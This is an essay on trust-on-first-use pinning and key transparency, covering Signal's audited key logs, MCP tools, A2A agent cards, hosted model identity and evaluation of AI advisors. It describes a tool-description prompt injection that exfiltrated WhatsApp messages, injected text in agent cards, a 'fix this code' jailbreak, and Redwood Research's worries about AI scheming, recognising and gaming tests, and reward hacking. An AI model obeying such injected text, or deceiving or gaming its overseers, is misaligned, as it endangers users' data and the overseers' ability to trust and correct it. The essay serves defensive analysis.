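Yen describes three kinds of check. Alice's app regularly looks up her own phone number and username and compares the logged key with the one on her phone. Bob's app looks up Alice's key when he taps "Verify automatically" on the safety number screen, which he should do from time to time. Auditors follow the log as it grows, check that each edition of the index differs from the previous one only by the new entry and that nobody has altered older entries, and then sign the tree head.

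Each check is easy to evade on its own. Alice's check of her own key doesn't help if Bob sees a different log. Bob can't detect a false key by checking repeatedly if the key stays the same. The auditors will sign a log containing a false key, because they can't distinguish a false entry from one that Signal added when Alice bought a new phone.

An attacker who controls Signal's server has much less room when all three checks are running.

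| How the attacker gives Bob a false key | What exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves it out of the log | Bob's check, because the log has a different key |
| Adds it to the log that everyone sees | Alice's next self-check |
| Adds it, then restores the real key before Alice's self-check | Bob's next check, because the key has changed |
| Shows Bob a separate log | The missing auditors' signatures |

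In the third case, Bob sees only that Alice's key has changed, which normally means she has a new phone. He still has to ask her about it over another channel.

Signal's app needs signatures from three auditors, run by Cloudflare, the security firm Trail of Bits and Signal itself. Because Signal runs one of them, some accounts, including Yen's, mention only two outside auditors. An attacker who has taken over Signal's servers may well control Signal's auditor too, so protection against such an attacker comes mainly from the other two.

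Auditors need time to process new entries, and the app accepts signatures up to seven days old. Trail of Bits concludes that a fully malicious server could show a user a false log for at most a week before the app warns them.

### What the green checkmark leaves out

A week is long enough to intercept a source's first message to a journalist. The attacker can't remove the evidence afterwards by switching Bob back to the real log, because his phone rejects any log that doesn't extend the one it has already seen. But McMillion warns that a phone is less able to detect such an attack if it loses its stored data during the delay, so Bob may never find out about the attack if he reinstalls Signal on day five.

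A larger gap is that Bob's app checks his own entries in the background but checks Alice's only when he taps the button. If he never taps, an attacker can send him a false key without touching the log, and neither Alice's phone nor the auditors will notice. Tapping a button is far less trouble than comparing digits for eight minutes, so more people will probably do it. Suppose that one in 50 people who receive a false key taps the button and acts on the result (an invented figure). An attack on 100 people would then have an 87% chance of exposure, compared with 10% under the earlier estimate of one in a thousand, but a single target who never taps would be no safer than before.

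The warning is also vague. If Alice's app finds an unexpected key under her name, it shows a message that Automatic Key Verification is "currently unavailable for your device". She might see the same message for a harmless reason, such as a wrong clock setting. Signal's help page *What is Automatic Key Verification?* tells users that a missing or changing status doesn't indicate a compromised chat. That is almost always true, but it encourages people to ignore the only sign they would get of a real attack. Even with a clearer warning, several of the Vienna students thought the app was broken.

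Bob can use the automatic check only if his phone has Alice's current phone number. If they met through usernames, or she has changed her number since, he has to compare safety numbers by hand. Journalists and activists are among the people most likely to need the check, but they also have good reason to keep their phone numbers private.

Account takeovers also go undetected because the log correctly records the intruder's key as the account's, and Alice may no longer have a working installation to run the self-check.

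Yen writes that the system provides the same assurance as comparing safety numbers. It seems to provide less against a targeted attack, since two people who scan each other's codes in person find a false key at once. In everyday use, though, it may provide more, because software doesn't accept a near match as identical, as people did in 43.5% of cases with 60-digit numbers, and Alice's app runs its self-checks even if she doesn't know about them.

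### WhatsApp, Apple and an unfinished standard

Signal adopted key logs fairly late. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage both launched theirs in 2023, according to a Cloudflare timeline. Apple's Contact Key Verification alerts users to suspicious keys only if both people in a conversation have turned it on. Users can also compare a short code themselves.

Cloudflare has audited WhatsApp's log since September 2024, as Meunier and Galicer explained in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. It publishes its results, and anyone can use a public interface to repeat the verification on their own computer, according to Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*. This reduces how much users have to trust Cloudflare, provided that somebody repeats the verification.

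Key transparency still has no finished standard. The IETF working group planned to submit its main protocol for approval in November 2025, but it was still working on the protocol when McMillion and Linker published another draft on 2 November 2026. The group has agreed on the document that describes the overall architecture. It wants to try the protocol in working software before settling the details. Slides for an IETF meeting in March 2026 list Signal's server and app among the implementations. Signal built them from an earlier draft and made its own changes.

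### Vouching and witnessing

Critics can fairly say that this brings back the intermediaries that TOFU and safety numbers were meant to avoid. Signal chose the auditors, and users can't replace them. McMillion states that the method assumes the auditor won't conspire with the log's operator. Perspectives similarly depends on a central notary authority, which signs the daily list of notaries and whose public key comes with the client software. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* points out that Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal and also carries a large share of web traffic.

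Defenders answer that an auditor makes a much smaller claim than a certificate authority. An authority vouches for a key, and the browser has to rely on its judgment. An auditor attests only that Bob sees the same log as everyone else. Alice's phone already has her key, so it can check her entry in the log. The auditor's signature lets Bob benefit from that check without contacting her.

Perspectives' notaries are also witnesses, but nobody with first-hand knowledge of a server's key has to confirm the keys they report. If an attacker stays next to the server longer than the required duration, even honest notaries will report the false key. Wendlandt and colleagues suggested that a server could query the notaries about its own keys and alert the administrator to any it didn't recognise, which would have added something like Signal's self-check.

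Witnesses can also be combined more safely than authorities. An attacker needs to compromise only one authority, so each extra one adds risk, whereas Signal's app requires every auditor to sign. If an attacker controls Signal's server and Signal's own auditor, and each of the other two auditors independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of signing a false log, the chance that both do is one in a million.

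That calculation depends heavily on the two auditors failing independently. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software from scratch, so it is unlikely to share a bug with Cloudflare's, and it says that nobody pays it for the work. But both companies and Signal are American, so one government could pressure all three at once. Because every signature is required, automatic verification would also fail for everyone if one auditor stopped working for more than a week.

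A system could work with some auditors absent, but McMillion requires at least a majority to sign. With five auditors and a threshold of two, the operator could show one log to A and B and another to C and D. Each pair would sign honestly, and users would accept both logs. With a threshold of three, at least one auditor would have to sign both logs.

Anyone who obtains two conflicting logs signed by the same auditor can publish them as proof of misconduct. This should deter a company whose business depends on its reputation. Certificate authorities face the same deterrent, since a false certificate also carries its issuer's signature. But the proof covers only conflicting logs. If Signal added a false key to the log that everyone sees, Alice could show when the entry appeared, but Signal could reply that she had registered a new phone, and nobody else could tell from the log who was right.

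The critics are right that users again depend on institutions they didn't choose. But this differs somewhat from the transitive trust of the certificate system, in which Bob accepts a key because somebody he trusts has judged it genuine. Here he depends on the auditors for one narrow fact, and a dishonest auditor can't deceive him without help from Signal's server and the other auditors. TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks* quotes Adam Boynton of the software company Jamf as saying that Signal has "moved the burden of proof off the user". That fairly describes the self-checks, though Bob still has to tap the button.

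Users could detect a false log without auditors. In one method that McMillion describes, a phone requests the tree head again over an anonymous connection. The server can't identify the user, so it can't reliably repeat the version it showed that person before. If it returns the matching version half the time, its chance of passing ten such checks is about one in a thousand. In another method, users compare tree heads directly, perhaps by scanning a QR code when they meet. This works only if the comparisons eventually link all users. If the people in one town never compare tree heads with anyone outside it, the server can show the whole town a different log.

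Signal doesn't offer either method as an alternative to its auditors. Users who don't want to depend on the auditors can turn off automatic verification and go back to comparing safety numbers.

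## Pinning in AI agent systems: tools, agent identities and model versions

Nearly all the pins described so far record cryptographic keys. Developers now also pin parts of AI agents, programs that let a language model act for a user, for instance by running commands or sending messages. An agent depends on a model, outside tools and sometimes other agents, and any of these can change while keeping the name that the user approved.

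| Pinned item | What the client stores | What it compares later | What can change unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tool | The tool's description and the inputs it accepts | The current description and inputs | The code that runs when the agent uses the tool |
| Another agent | Its publisher's public key | The signature on the agent's published profile | The agent's behaviour, and whether the profile is true |
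| A downloaded model | A hash of the model's files | A hash of the files now on disk | The instructions, settings and software around the model |
| A model on a provider's computers | A version name | The name only | The model itself |

### A tool that changes after approval

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes a client as an application that contains a language model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, and a server as a program that offers tools. Servers usually run on the user's own computer. For each tool, the server sends the client a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The client passes these to the model, which uses them to decide when and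 how to call the tool.

Unlike an SSH key, a tool description can harm the client that reads it, because the model may follow any instructions the description contains. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that changed a tool's description after the user had approved the tool. An agent was connected to two servers. One gave it access to the user's WhatsApp account, and the other, which belonged to the attacker, offered a harmless-looking tool that supplied a fact of the day. The attacker's server later replaced that tool's description with instructions to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's recent message history. The client, Cursor, showed the outgoing message for approval, but a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text off the edge of the window.

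Willison noted that some clients showed users a tool's description at first but didn't tell them when it changed. He recommended that clients show the initial description and tell users about any changes.

Pinning a server's key, as SSH does, lets a client detect another server impersonating the original. A pinned key would not have helped here, because the attacker ran the server that the user approved. The client has to pin the server's tool descriptions.

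### Block, review, store, compare, block again

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced a program that applies TOFU to these descriptions. It sits between the client and the server, and works as follows:

1. When the user installs a server, the program blocks all of its tools and keeps their descriptions from the model.
2. The user reads the server's general instructions, the tool descriptions and the descriptions of the inputs in a separate window.
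3. If the user approves them, the program stores them in a local database and lets the model use the tools.
4. From then on, it compares whatever the server sends with the stored copy.
5. If a tool is new, or its description or inputs have changed, the program blocks that tool until the user has reviewed it. If the general instructions have changed, it blocks the whole server.

The first review is more useful here than in SSH because anyone can read a description and notice an instruction to forward private messages, whereas a user can't check a fingerprint without a second copy to compare it with. The program also displays hidden control characters, which an attacker could use to conceal text. Readers may still miss subtler instructions.

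Trail of Bits warned that the reviews could cause alert fatigue. A company that offers tools for a large online service may revise them every time the service changes. Users who must review tools constantly may miss signs of an attack or stop using the program. For servers that change often, Trail of Bits suggested that an organisation's security engineers do the reviews for everyone. Most users would then rely on an intermediary again, but one inside their own organisation, much like the authority that signs SSH host certificates for example.org.

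The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes the same gap under the heading "Poor approval workflows". Even when a client asks for approval, a server that the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or reach new data without further approval. The guidance includes the WhatsApp attack among its examples and reports that the server switched descriptions after its second use. It advises organisations to sign MCP messages, log every tool call and keep an inventory of the versions they run. Signatures would stop an outsider from altering a description on its way to the client, but an approved server could still sign a malicious description of its own.

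### Do clients ask again?

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) investigated what eight products do when an approved tool changes. They built a server with a file-reading tool. Mid-session, the server removed a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an input for a web address, but kept the tool's name and description. It then announced that its tool list had changed. The client fetched the new list and called the tool with a value that the old schema would have rejected.

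Ameur and colleagues ran four of the products this way, read the source code of a fifth and relied on documentation for the other three. They could determine how six of the eight behaved, and none of the six asked for approval again. The code editor VS Code and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, attach an approval to the tool's name, so the approval stays valid when the tool changes. This is like an SSH client that stores the names of the servers it has accepted but not their keys. One scanner stored a hash, but only of the description, so it gave no warning. A software development kit from Vercel could detect the change if the developer turned that feature on.

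The evidence about finished applications is weaker than the total suggests. Ameur and colleagues ran four products: three kits for building clients and the scanner. They had the source code for VS Code but only the documentation for Claude Code. They couldn't determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do.

Some applications don't require approval the first time either. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) paired 269 tools that could do damage with 25 open-source applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run under the default settings without anyone having to approve it.

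### How often a strict pin would interrupt

Ameur and colleagues also measured how much work pinning would create. They collected 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and counted how often different rules would have required the user to reapprove an existing tool.

| When the client asks again | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| After any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 |
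| After any change to the inputs it accepts | 1,197 |
| Unless the new inputs clearly give the agent no extra freedom | 645 |
| Only if calls that used to work might now fail | 617 |

The rule in the last row imposes little burden, but it would have silently accepted 412 changes that widened what a tool could do. Many were trivial, but Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 added or widened an input that controls something consequential, such as where data goes or which program runs. In one case, a tool for running commands on the user's computer gained an input that let the agent choose the command interpreter.

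A client that pins the whole definition would ask about 26 times for each of those 76 changes. Under the rule in the third row, which Ameur and colleagues propose, it would ask eight or nine times. But that rule ignores descriptions, so it wouldn't stop an attack like the one on WhatsApp, which worked through the description. Of the 2,004 requests under full pinning, 807 came from changes to wording alone. These requests are a nuisance, but a client that skips them gives up the protection Trail of Bits designed its program to provide.

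The counts don't show how often a typical user would be interrupted. Servers from MCP's official collection produced only 109 of the 2,004 requests, and popular servers from other developers produced the rest.

A census of the public MCP registry, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), suggests that malicious changes are rare by comparison. It covered all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Among those 8,900 servers, 40.6% had made at least one change that left every identifier the same, such as rewriting the server's description. The census also found that 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Of the servers that changed at all, at least half did so on the day they were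 first published.

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, so the share of servers with such instructions is probably at most 0.027%. At that limit, about six servers in the whole registry would contain them, compared with 3,242 that had rewritten their own description at least once. The comparison is rough because the registry doesn't record tool descriptions and the scanner would have missed well-disguised instructions. But it implies more than 500 innocent changes for every malicious server, close to the invented 1,000 to one in the SSH examples.

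### What people approve

The only large published figures on how users answer an agent's requests come from a developer, Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they seem to read some requests much more closely than others.

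Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

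The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within the study, a decline that Trail of Bits had warned about.

These prompts were about commands, not changed tools. If people accepted changed tools as readily, *a* in the earlier model would be 0.864, and the chance of a successful attack over 1,000 connections would be 58%, compared with 63% for a client that never checked anything.

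Many users have stopped reading individual permission prompts. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic's automatic check is a second AI system that decides whether each action is safe. It doesn't get tired, and it examines what the agent is about to do instead of the tool's own description. But the user now relies on an intermediary's judgment, and the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

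### The code behind the description

Pinning a tool's description doesn't stop the tool's behaviour from changing. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial terms and uploading what it finds. The tool is still described as providing a daily wallpaper, so the description matches the pin. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists this kind of change separately from a swapped description. It also notes that an attacker can cause the change without the publisher's involvement by tampering with a package the tool depends on. When Ameur and colleagues tested a change of behaviour that left the schema identical, it got past every rule they tried, including full pinning.

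If the server runs on the user's own computer, the client can also store a hash of the installed package, as Kraishan recommends. The hash changes with any edit to the package's code, but not with edits to packages it downloads separately. A mismatch shows only that the package has changed. Few users could judge the new code themselves, so most would have to trust the publisher or someone else who had reviewed it.

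A client can't hash the code of a tool that runs on someone else's computer. It sees only the tool's description and results, and the operator can change the code between calls. A client that stored the server's address would detect the 370 moves that Kraishan counted, but not new code at the same address.

*ETDI* proposes that publishers sign each version of a tool's definition and that clients ask for approval whenever the version changes. This would prevent outsiders from passing off a false definition as the publisher's. It would not stop the wallpaper tool, because its publisher changed the code without changing the signed definition.

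### Signed agent cards

Agents can also hand tasks to other agents. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in April 2025. An agent's publisher puts a file called an agent card at a standard web address. The card gives the agent's name, a description of its skills, the address for requests and the ways to log in. Another agent reads the card and uses its language model to decide whether to delegate the task, usually without a person looking at the card.

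The publisher can sign the card after putting it into a standard form with fixed spacing and a fixed order. Without this step, two cards with the same content but different spacing would have different hashes. The client rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature. According to AG2's developer guide *card signing*, the signature remains valid after someone stores the card or passes it on through a registry, whereas an encrypted web connection protects the card only on its way to the client.

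As with SSH, the client still has to find out whose key it is. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the signature can include a web address for fetching the public key. However, an attacker can supply such an address too. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026) tells operators to decide which signers they accept and how they obtain the keys. They could use a certificate authority, an out-of-band check or TOFU.

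An operator also has to choose between pinning the key and pinning the card. If the operator pins the key, the publisher can revise the card without triggering an alert, but could also add false claims. Pinning a hash of the card detects every revision but requires more reviews.

A card can have a correct signature from the right publisher and still contain false claims. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) make this point in *We Have All the Cards*, a study of cards in use. They queried 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, a sign that the protocol is still young. Two people read each card independently and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they classed 282 of the 310 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, from a cryptocurrency research service, contained a statement in the middle of ordinary advertising that its agent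 "should be the top recommendation", which a language model might take as an instruction.

A signature would have confirmed that this sentence came from the publisher. The two readers judged only the text, so the study doesn't show how many of the 282 benign cards describe their agents accurately. An agent with a modest, truthful-looking card can still do something else once it receives a task.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also had nine language models judge the cards. The model that agreed most with the human readers caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. On a separate set of 260 invented malicious or suspicious cards, the nine models' detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, so the protection a client gets from such a judge depends heavily on which model it uses.

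### Weights and version names

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. When a developer publishes the weights, a user can download them and store a hash of the files. If a hash computed later matches the stored one, the weights have not changed. If the developer has also published a hash of the files somewhere separate, the user can check the first download against it.

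The hash covers only the files. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that two systems with the same weights can behave differently. They may, for example, have different tools or different system prompts, which are the standing instructions an operator gives the model. An operator can also store a hash of the system prompt. Even with everything fixed, the same question may get different answers, because the software normally picks each word partly at random. A match therefore identifies the model but can't be used to predict exactly what it will do.

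Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended uses and test results. Otsuka and colleagues note that nothing cryptographically links a model card to the model someone is running.

Most people never have a model's weights. They send requests to a provider's computers and name the version they want. A program can request the same exact version every time, and developers often call this pinning. But the version name is a label that isn't computed from the weights, so the client has nothing to check it against. The provider's web certificate shows that the client has reached the provider, not which model will answer.

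Users take a bigger risk when they go through a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models. *KBF* (2026) explains that the best models cost much more to use than small ones, so a relay can charge for a top model and quietly serve a small one. It cites measurements by Zhang and colleagues, who found deceptive claims about models at unofficial services of this kind, called "shadow APIs", so customers who asked for a model by its usual name couldn't assume they were getting it.

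### Testing which model answers

Several research groups published tests in 2026 that try to identify a model from its answers. The tester sends the same questions to the relay and to a source known to run the right model, usually the developer's own service.

*KBF* uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. The tester keeps those that the genuine model answers consistently, and prefers ones that a cheaper model answers differently. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead asks each question repeatedly, because a model's answers vary, and compares how often each answer comes up. It then combines the results for all questions into one statistical test.

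The number of questions needed depends on how often the relay cheats. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula. Let ε be the share of requests that the relay diverts to another model, and q the chance that one diverted answer gives the substitution away. Each question then exposes the relay with probability εq, and the chance that m questions all fail to do so is about e^(−εqm). To keep that chance down to δ, the tester needs

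m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

With q = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 (invented figures), 15 questions are enough if the relay replaces the model every time. The tester needs 150 if the relay diverts one request in ten, and 1,500 if it diverts one in a hundred. Diverting fewer requests makes the relay much harder to catch, but it also saves less money.

Honest relays can fail these tests too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* uses a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, someone who tested an honest relay every week would get two or three false alarms a year, so it would be unwise to accuse a company based on a single result.

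The same work also tried to detect relays that cheat by running the right model with each weight stored in 4 bits instead of 16. This cuts the memory needed to about a quarter but may make the answers worse. In tests on a small version of the Chinese model Qwen3, the method could detect this with suitable questions, but success depended on both the model and the questions. Given eight answers, the method did no better than chance at detecting a slight change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. This helps honest relays, which may adjust the setting for good reasons.

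According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), very similar models can overlap so much in behaviour that tests that try to tell them apart by their answers alone often aren't robust. Many stronger methods need access to the model's internals, which providers don't give to customers.

All of these comparisons assume that the developer's own service is genuine. If the developer changes the model without changing its name, the relay and the reference change together, and the relay still passes the comparison. To detect this, a user has to save the model's answers to a set of questions at the start and repeat the questions later, which amounts to TOFU for a model's behaviour. A clear difference in the answers would show that something had changed, but, as with an SSH warning, the user would still have to find out whether it was a new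 model, a different setting or a new system prompt.

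## Checking an AI advisor directly

The pins described in the previous section let a user check whether a model, tool or agent has changed since they approved it, but they don't help the user decide whether to approve it in the first place. That decision is hardest for an AI advisor, an AI system whose judgment people rely on when they can't fully check its answers.

Suppose a water company wants an AI system to recommend which of its old pipes to replace first. The chief engineer is the overseer, the person responsible for deciding whether and how far to rely on the system. She can rely on it because a party she trusts, such as a regulator or another AI system, has vouched for it. Or she can test it herself, for instance on pipes the company dug up last year, whose condition she knows but the system doesn't.

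*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers reliance on a far larger scale. Deferring here means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood expects this to become harder to avoid as AI systems become more capable. For deference to go well, the systems must not be scheming, which means secretly pursuing their own aims while appearing cooperative. They must also do good work on problems where people can't readily check the results.

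Redwood Research wants people to test the first such systems directly. Those systems would then help decide whether to rely on more capable ones, so the whole chain of vouching would depend on the first direct check. If, for illustration, each generation had a 95% chance of choosing a trustworthy successor, ten generations would all choose well only about 60% of the time. Redwood Research hopes instead that each generation will be better than the last at improving and judging its successors. It is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but concedes that starting the process may be very hard.

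An AI system can also be the one that defers. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that hands a decision to a mentor, such as a person, when it estimates that the mentor would do clearly better than the agent would in its own worst-case forecast. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, the agent defers less and less often as it learns and eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor.

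### Four parts of TOFU and their counterparts

Applying TOFU to an AI advisor is an inference from network security, since TOFU wasn't designed for judging advice. Evidence from AI systems supports some of the parallels, but others rest mainly on argument.

| Part of TOFU | Counterpart for an AI advisor | Evidence from AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First use | An initial evaluation | Mostly arguments about what tests can miss |
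| Fingerprint | A hash of the weights, or a repeated test of behaviour | Experiments that identify models by their answers |
| Key change | A new model, prompt, tool or context | Counts of how often agents' tools change |
| Lockout | Retirement or withdrawal of the advisor | The withdrawal of two models in June 2026 |

### The initial evaluation

An SSH client that accepts a server's first key has no evidence that the key is right, but an overseer can get evidence about an AI advisor by giving it some work and looking at the results.

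Redwood Research lists several kinds of test. The simplest is a trial on the real job. Testers can also set narrow exam questions, or choose a field where answers are easier to check and see whether the AI makes progress there. If they remove a field's known results from the training data, they can see whether the AI rediscovers them. An institute's unpublished research serves the same purpose, since the AI is unlikely to have seen it in training. In a sting operation, testers give the AI an easy chance to misbehave and see whether it does.

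Finding no serious errors in an evaluation may be weak evidence that an advisor is reliable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the pipe advisor gives seriously wrong advice on one question in 1,000 and the engineer needs ten minutes to check an answer. In a 40-hour evaluation she can check 240 answers, and there is a 79% chance that none contains a serious error. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would have to check about 3,000 answers, which would take 500 hours.

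This calculation assumes that the advisor treats test questions like real ones. Redwood Research gives two reasons why it might not. A test can be so obvious that the AI behaves differently without meaning to deceive anyone. An AI might also reason about which tests people are likely to run and make sure it does well on those. If the pipe advisor recognised nine test questions in ten and answered those perfectly, the engineer would learn something from only a tenth of its answers. She would then have to check about 30,000 answers, which would take about 5,000 hours.

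These arguments cover what could go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. Redwood Research points to a related problem in recent leading models, which sometimes behave in ordinary use as if they were "reward hacking", or satisfying the measure of success instead of doing the task properly. That is evidence that good scores in training don't guarantee good conduct afterwards, but not that the models recognised a test.

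Much of Redwood Research's testing plan assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming and test recognition by other means. According to the plan, tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to withstand deliberate manipulation. So a direct evaluation can catch an incompetent advisor much more reliably than a dishonest one.

The engineer could partly address this by adapting Pham and Aura's idea of asking a server for its key again at random times. She could mix questions about the dug-up pipes in with her ordinary questions for as long as she uses the advisor. Redwood Research also suggests deceiving an AI about its situation, if necessary by building a whole fake world around it, and seeing whether its behaviour changes, though few water companies could afford that.

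### The same advisor, with the same flaws

After the evaluation, the engineer can use a hash of the advisor's weights or a set of saved questions and answers to recognise the advisor she approved, as described in the previous section. The hash shows whether the weights are the same, while the answers give a sample of the advisor's behaviour.

Neither check shows that the advisor's judgment is good. Suppose the advisor has always underestimated corrosion in clay soil, and the engineer missed this in her evaluation. The hash will match for years, and new answers will match the saved ones because both contain the same mistake. When the developer corrects the fault, the answers about clay will differ from the saved ones and she will get a warning. An SSH user who stored an attacker's key at first contact has the same problem, because the warning appears when he connects to the real server.

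A long record of good advice is better evidence than a match, though it covers only the kinds of questions the advisor has faced. Gutmann proposed that trust in a key should grow with safe use, which works because each login through a different network tests the same key again. But a thousand sound recommendations about ordinary water pipes are little evidence that an advisor will be right about whether to reinforce a dam. According to Redwood Research, developers will have to generalise from work that people can check to work that they can't, including decisions where even one mistake would be unacceptable. Some of those decisions, such as whether to build a more capable AI, are also too dangerous to rehearse.

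An advisor's conduct can also change while its weights stay the same, and the hash would still match. Redwood Research worries that an AI's aims could drift as it works through the equivalent of years of human labour and learns more about its situation. Someone could also feed it text that takes control of it and spreads to other copies.

### When the overseer knows less than the advisor

Comparing two key fingerprints takes patience but no expertise, and a cheap laptop can authenticate a far more powerful server. Judging an AI's advice is different because the overseer has to understand the subject.

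The engineer may not recognise an error when she sees it. If she recognises only half of the serious errors, she has to check 6,000 answers instead of 3,000 to have the same chance of catching one. If all the errors are of a kind she can't recognise, she won't catch any however many answers she checks, and she can't tell from the results that she is missing them.

Redwood Research thinks the time needed to check an AI's work is a greater obstacle than the difficulty of running long tests. Suppose people plan to let AI systems work alone for five months at 50 times human speed. They could first run a one-month trial, in which the AI would do about four years' worth of human work. The real task would be only five times as long. But where the work is messy and conceptual, checking it can take nearly as long as doing it, so people might need years to check the trial.

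An advisor chosen because its answers look good to its overseer may also have learned to imitate the overseer's judgment, including its mistakes. Redwood Research proposes looking for this by training models under deliberately weaker supervision and then evaluating them under better supervision. If the quality of supervision makes a big difference, the developers should worry about the errors that even their best supervision misses. Only someone who controls the training can run this experiment, so the water company can't.

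Cohen and Hutter point out a related weakness in having a person watch an AI and step in when something looks wrong. The person may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they could be trusted never to cause it by accident themselves.

Direct checks work best when events soon show whether the advisor was right. Somebody can go and look at a valve that the advisor says has stuck, but if it predicts that a pipe will last until 2045, the engineer has to judge its reasoning.

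### What a change costs

An SSH key either matches the pinned one or it doesn't, but an AI advisor's model, system prompt, tools, and context (the documents and earlier messages it is given) can each change separately. The context changes with every question, so the engineer can't re-evaluate the advisor after every change. She has to decide which changes require a new evaluation.

Refusing a change also has a disadvantage here that it doesn't have in SSH. A server's new host key does the same job as its old one, but a new model may give much better advice than the model it replaces. An overseer who always keeps the version she evaluated will gradually end up with worse advice than newer models could give her.

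Here is an invented example of the cost. An organisation uses 12 AI advisors, each advisor gets six updates a year, and a proper evaluation takes 40 hours:

12 × 6 × 40 = 2,880 hours a year

That is the work of about 1.7 full-time employees, at 1,700 hours a year each. Each 40-hour evaluation has a 79% chance of missing an error as rare as one in 1,000. With 500-hour evaluations, the total would be 36,000 hours, or about 21 employees.

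The organisation could save time by doing a full evaluation of each advisor once a year and spending four hours on a set of saved questions after each of the other five updates. That would take 720 hours. The short test would detect only changes that its questions covered, and the provider could make its biggest change in the month after the full evaluation.

Evaluations may also become careless if they are frequent. This is partly an inference from SSH users' habits, but the AI coding experiment described in the previous section gives it some support. Testers in that experiment became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they answered more prompts. The comparison is loose because an evaluation is a much bigger task than answering a prompt.

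### Whether to let somebody else do it

If 100 organisations use the same 12 advisors and each does its own evaluations, together they spend 288,000 hours a year. A shared institution could spend ten times as long on each evaluation as any one of them does, and the total would still fall by 90%. It could also hire specialists, and a developer might let it examine a model's internals, which customers normally can't see. For an overseer who knows much less than the advisor, these advantages are a strong argument for relying on someone else's check.

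The argument for direct checks is that the overseer doesn't inherit the voucher's mistakes. If an AI system that vouches for the pipe advisor has never learned about clay soil either, it will approve the advisor, and all 100 organisations will get the same bad advice. This is especially likely if the two systems have the same developer or learned from the same data. If the 100 engineers each evaluate the advisor themselves, with only a 5% chance each of noticing the fault, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will notice it and be able to warn the others.

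The 99.4% figure depends on the engineers making different mistakes. If they all studied the same textbook or use the same published test, they may all miss the fault. The figure is also an inference from probability and the earlier comparison of auditors, not a result from AI systems. Still, the water company has its own records of pipes whose condition it knows, which no outside evaluator has. It makes sense for the engineer to spend her 40 hours on those records rather than on a worse version of tests that a specialist has already run.

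### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models remained available.

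The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, describes how Fable 5 refused when researchers at Amazon asked it to review some code for security problems, but revealed the vulnerabilities when they then asked it to "fix this code".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. These were trusted cyber defenders, and Fable 5 was still restricted, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

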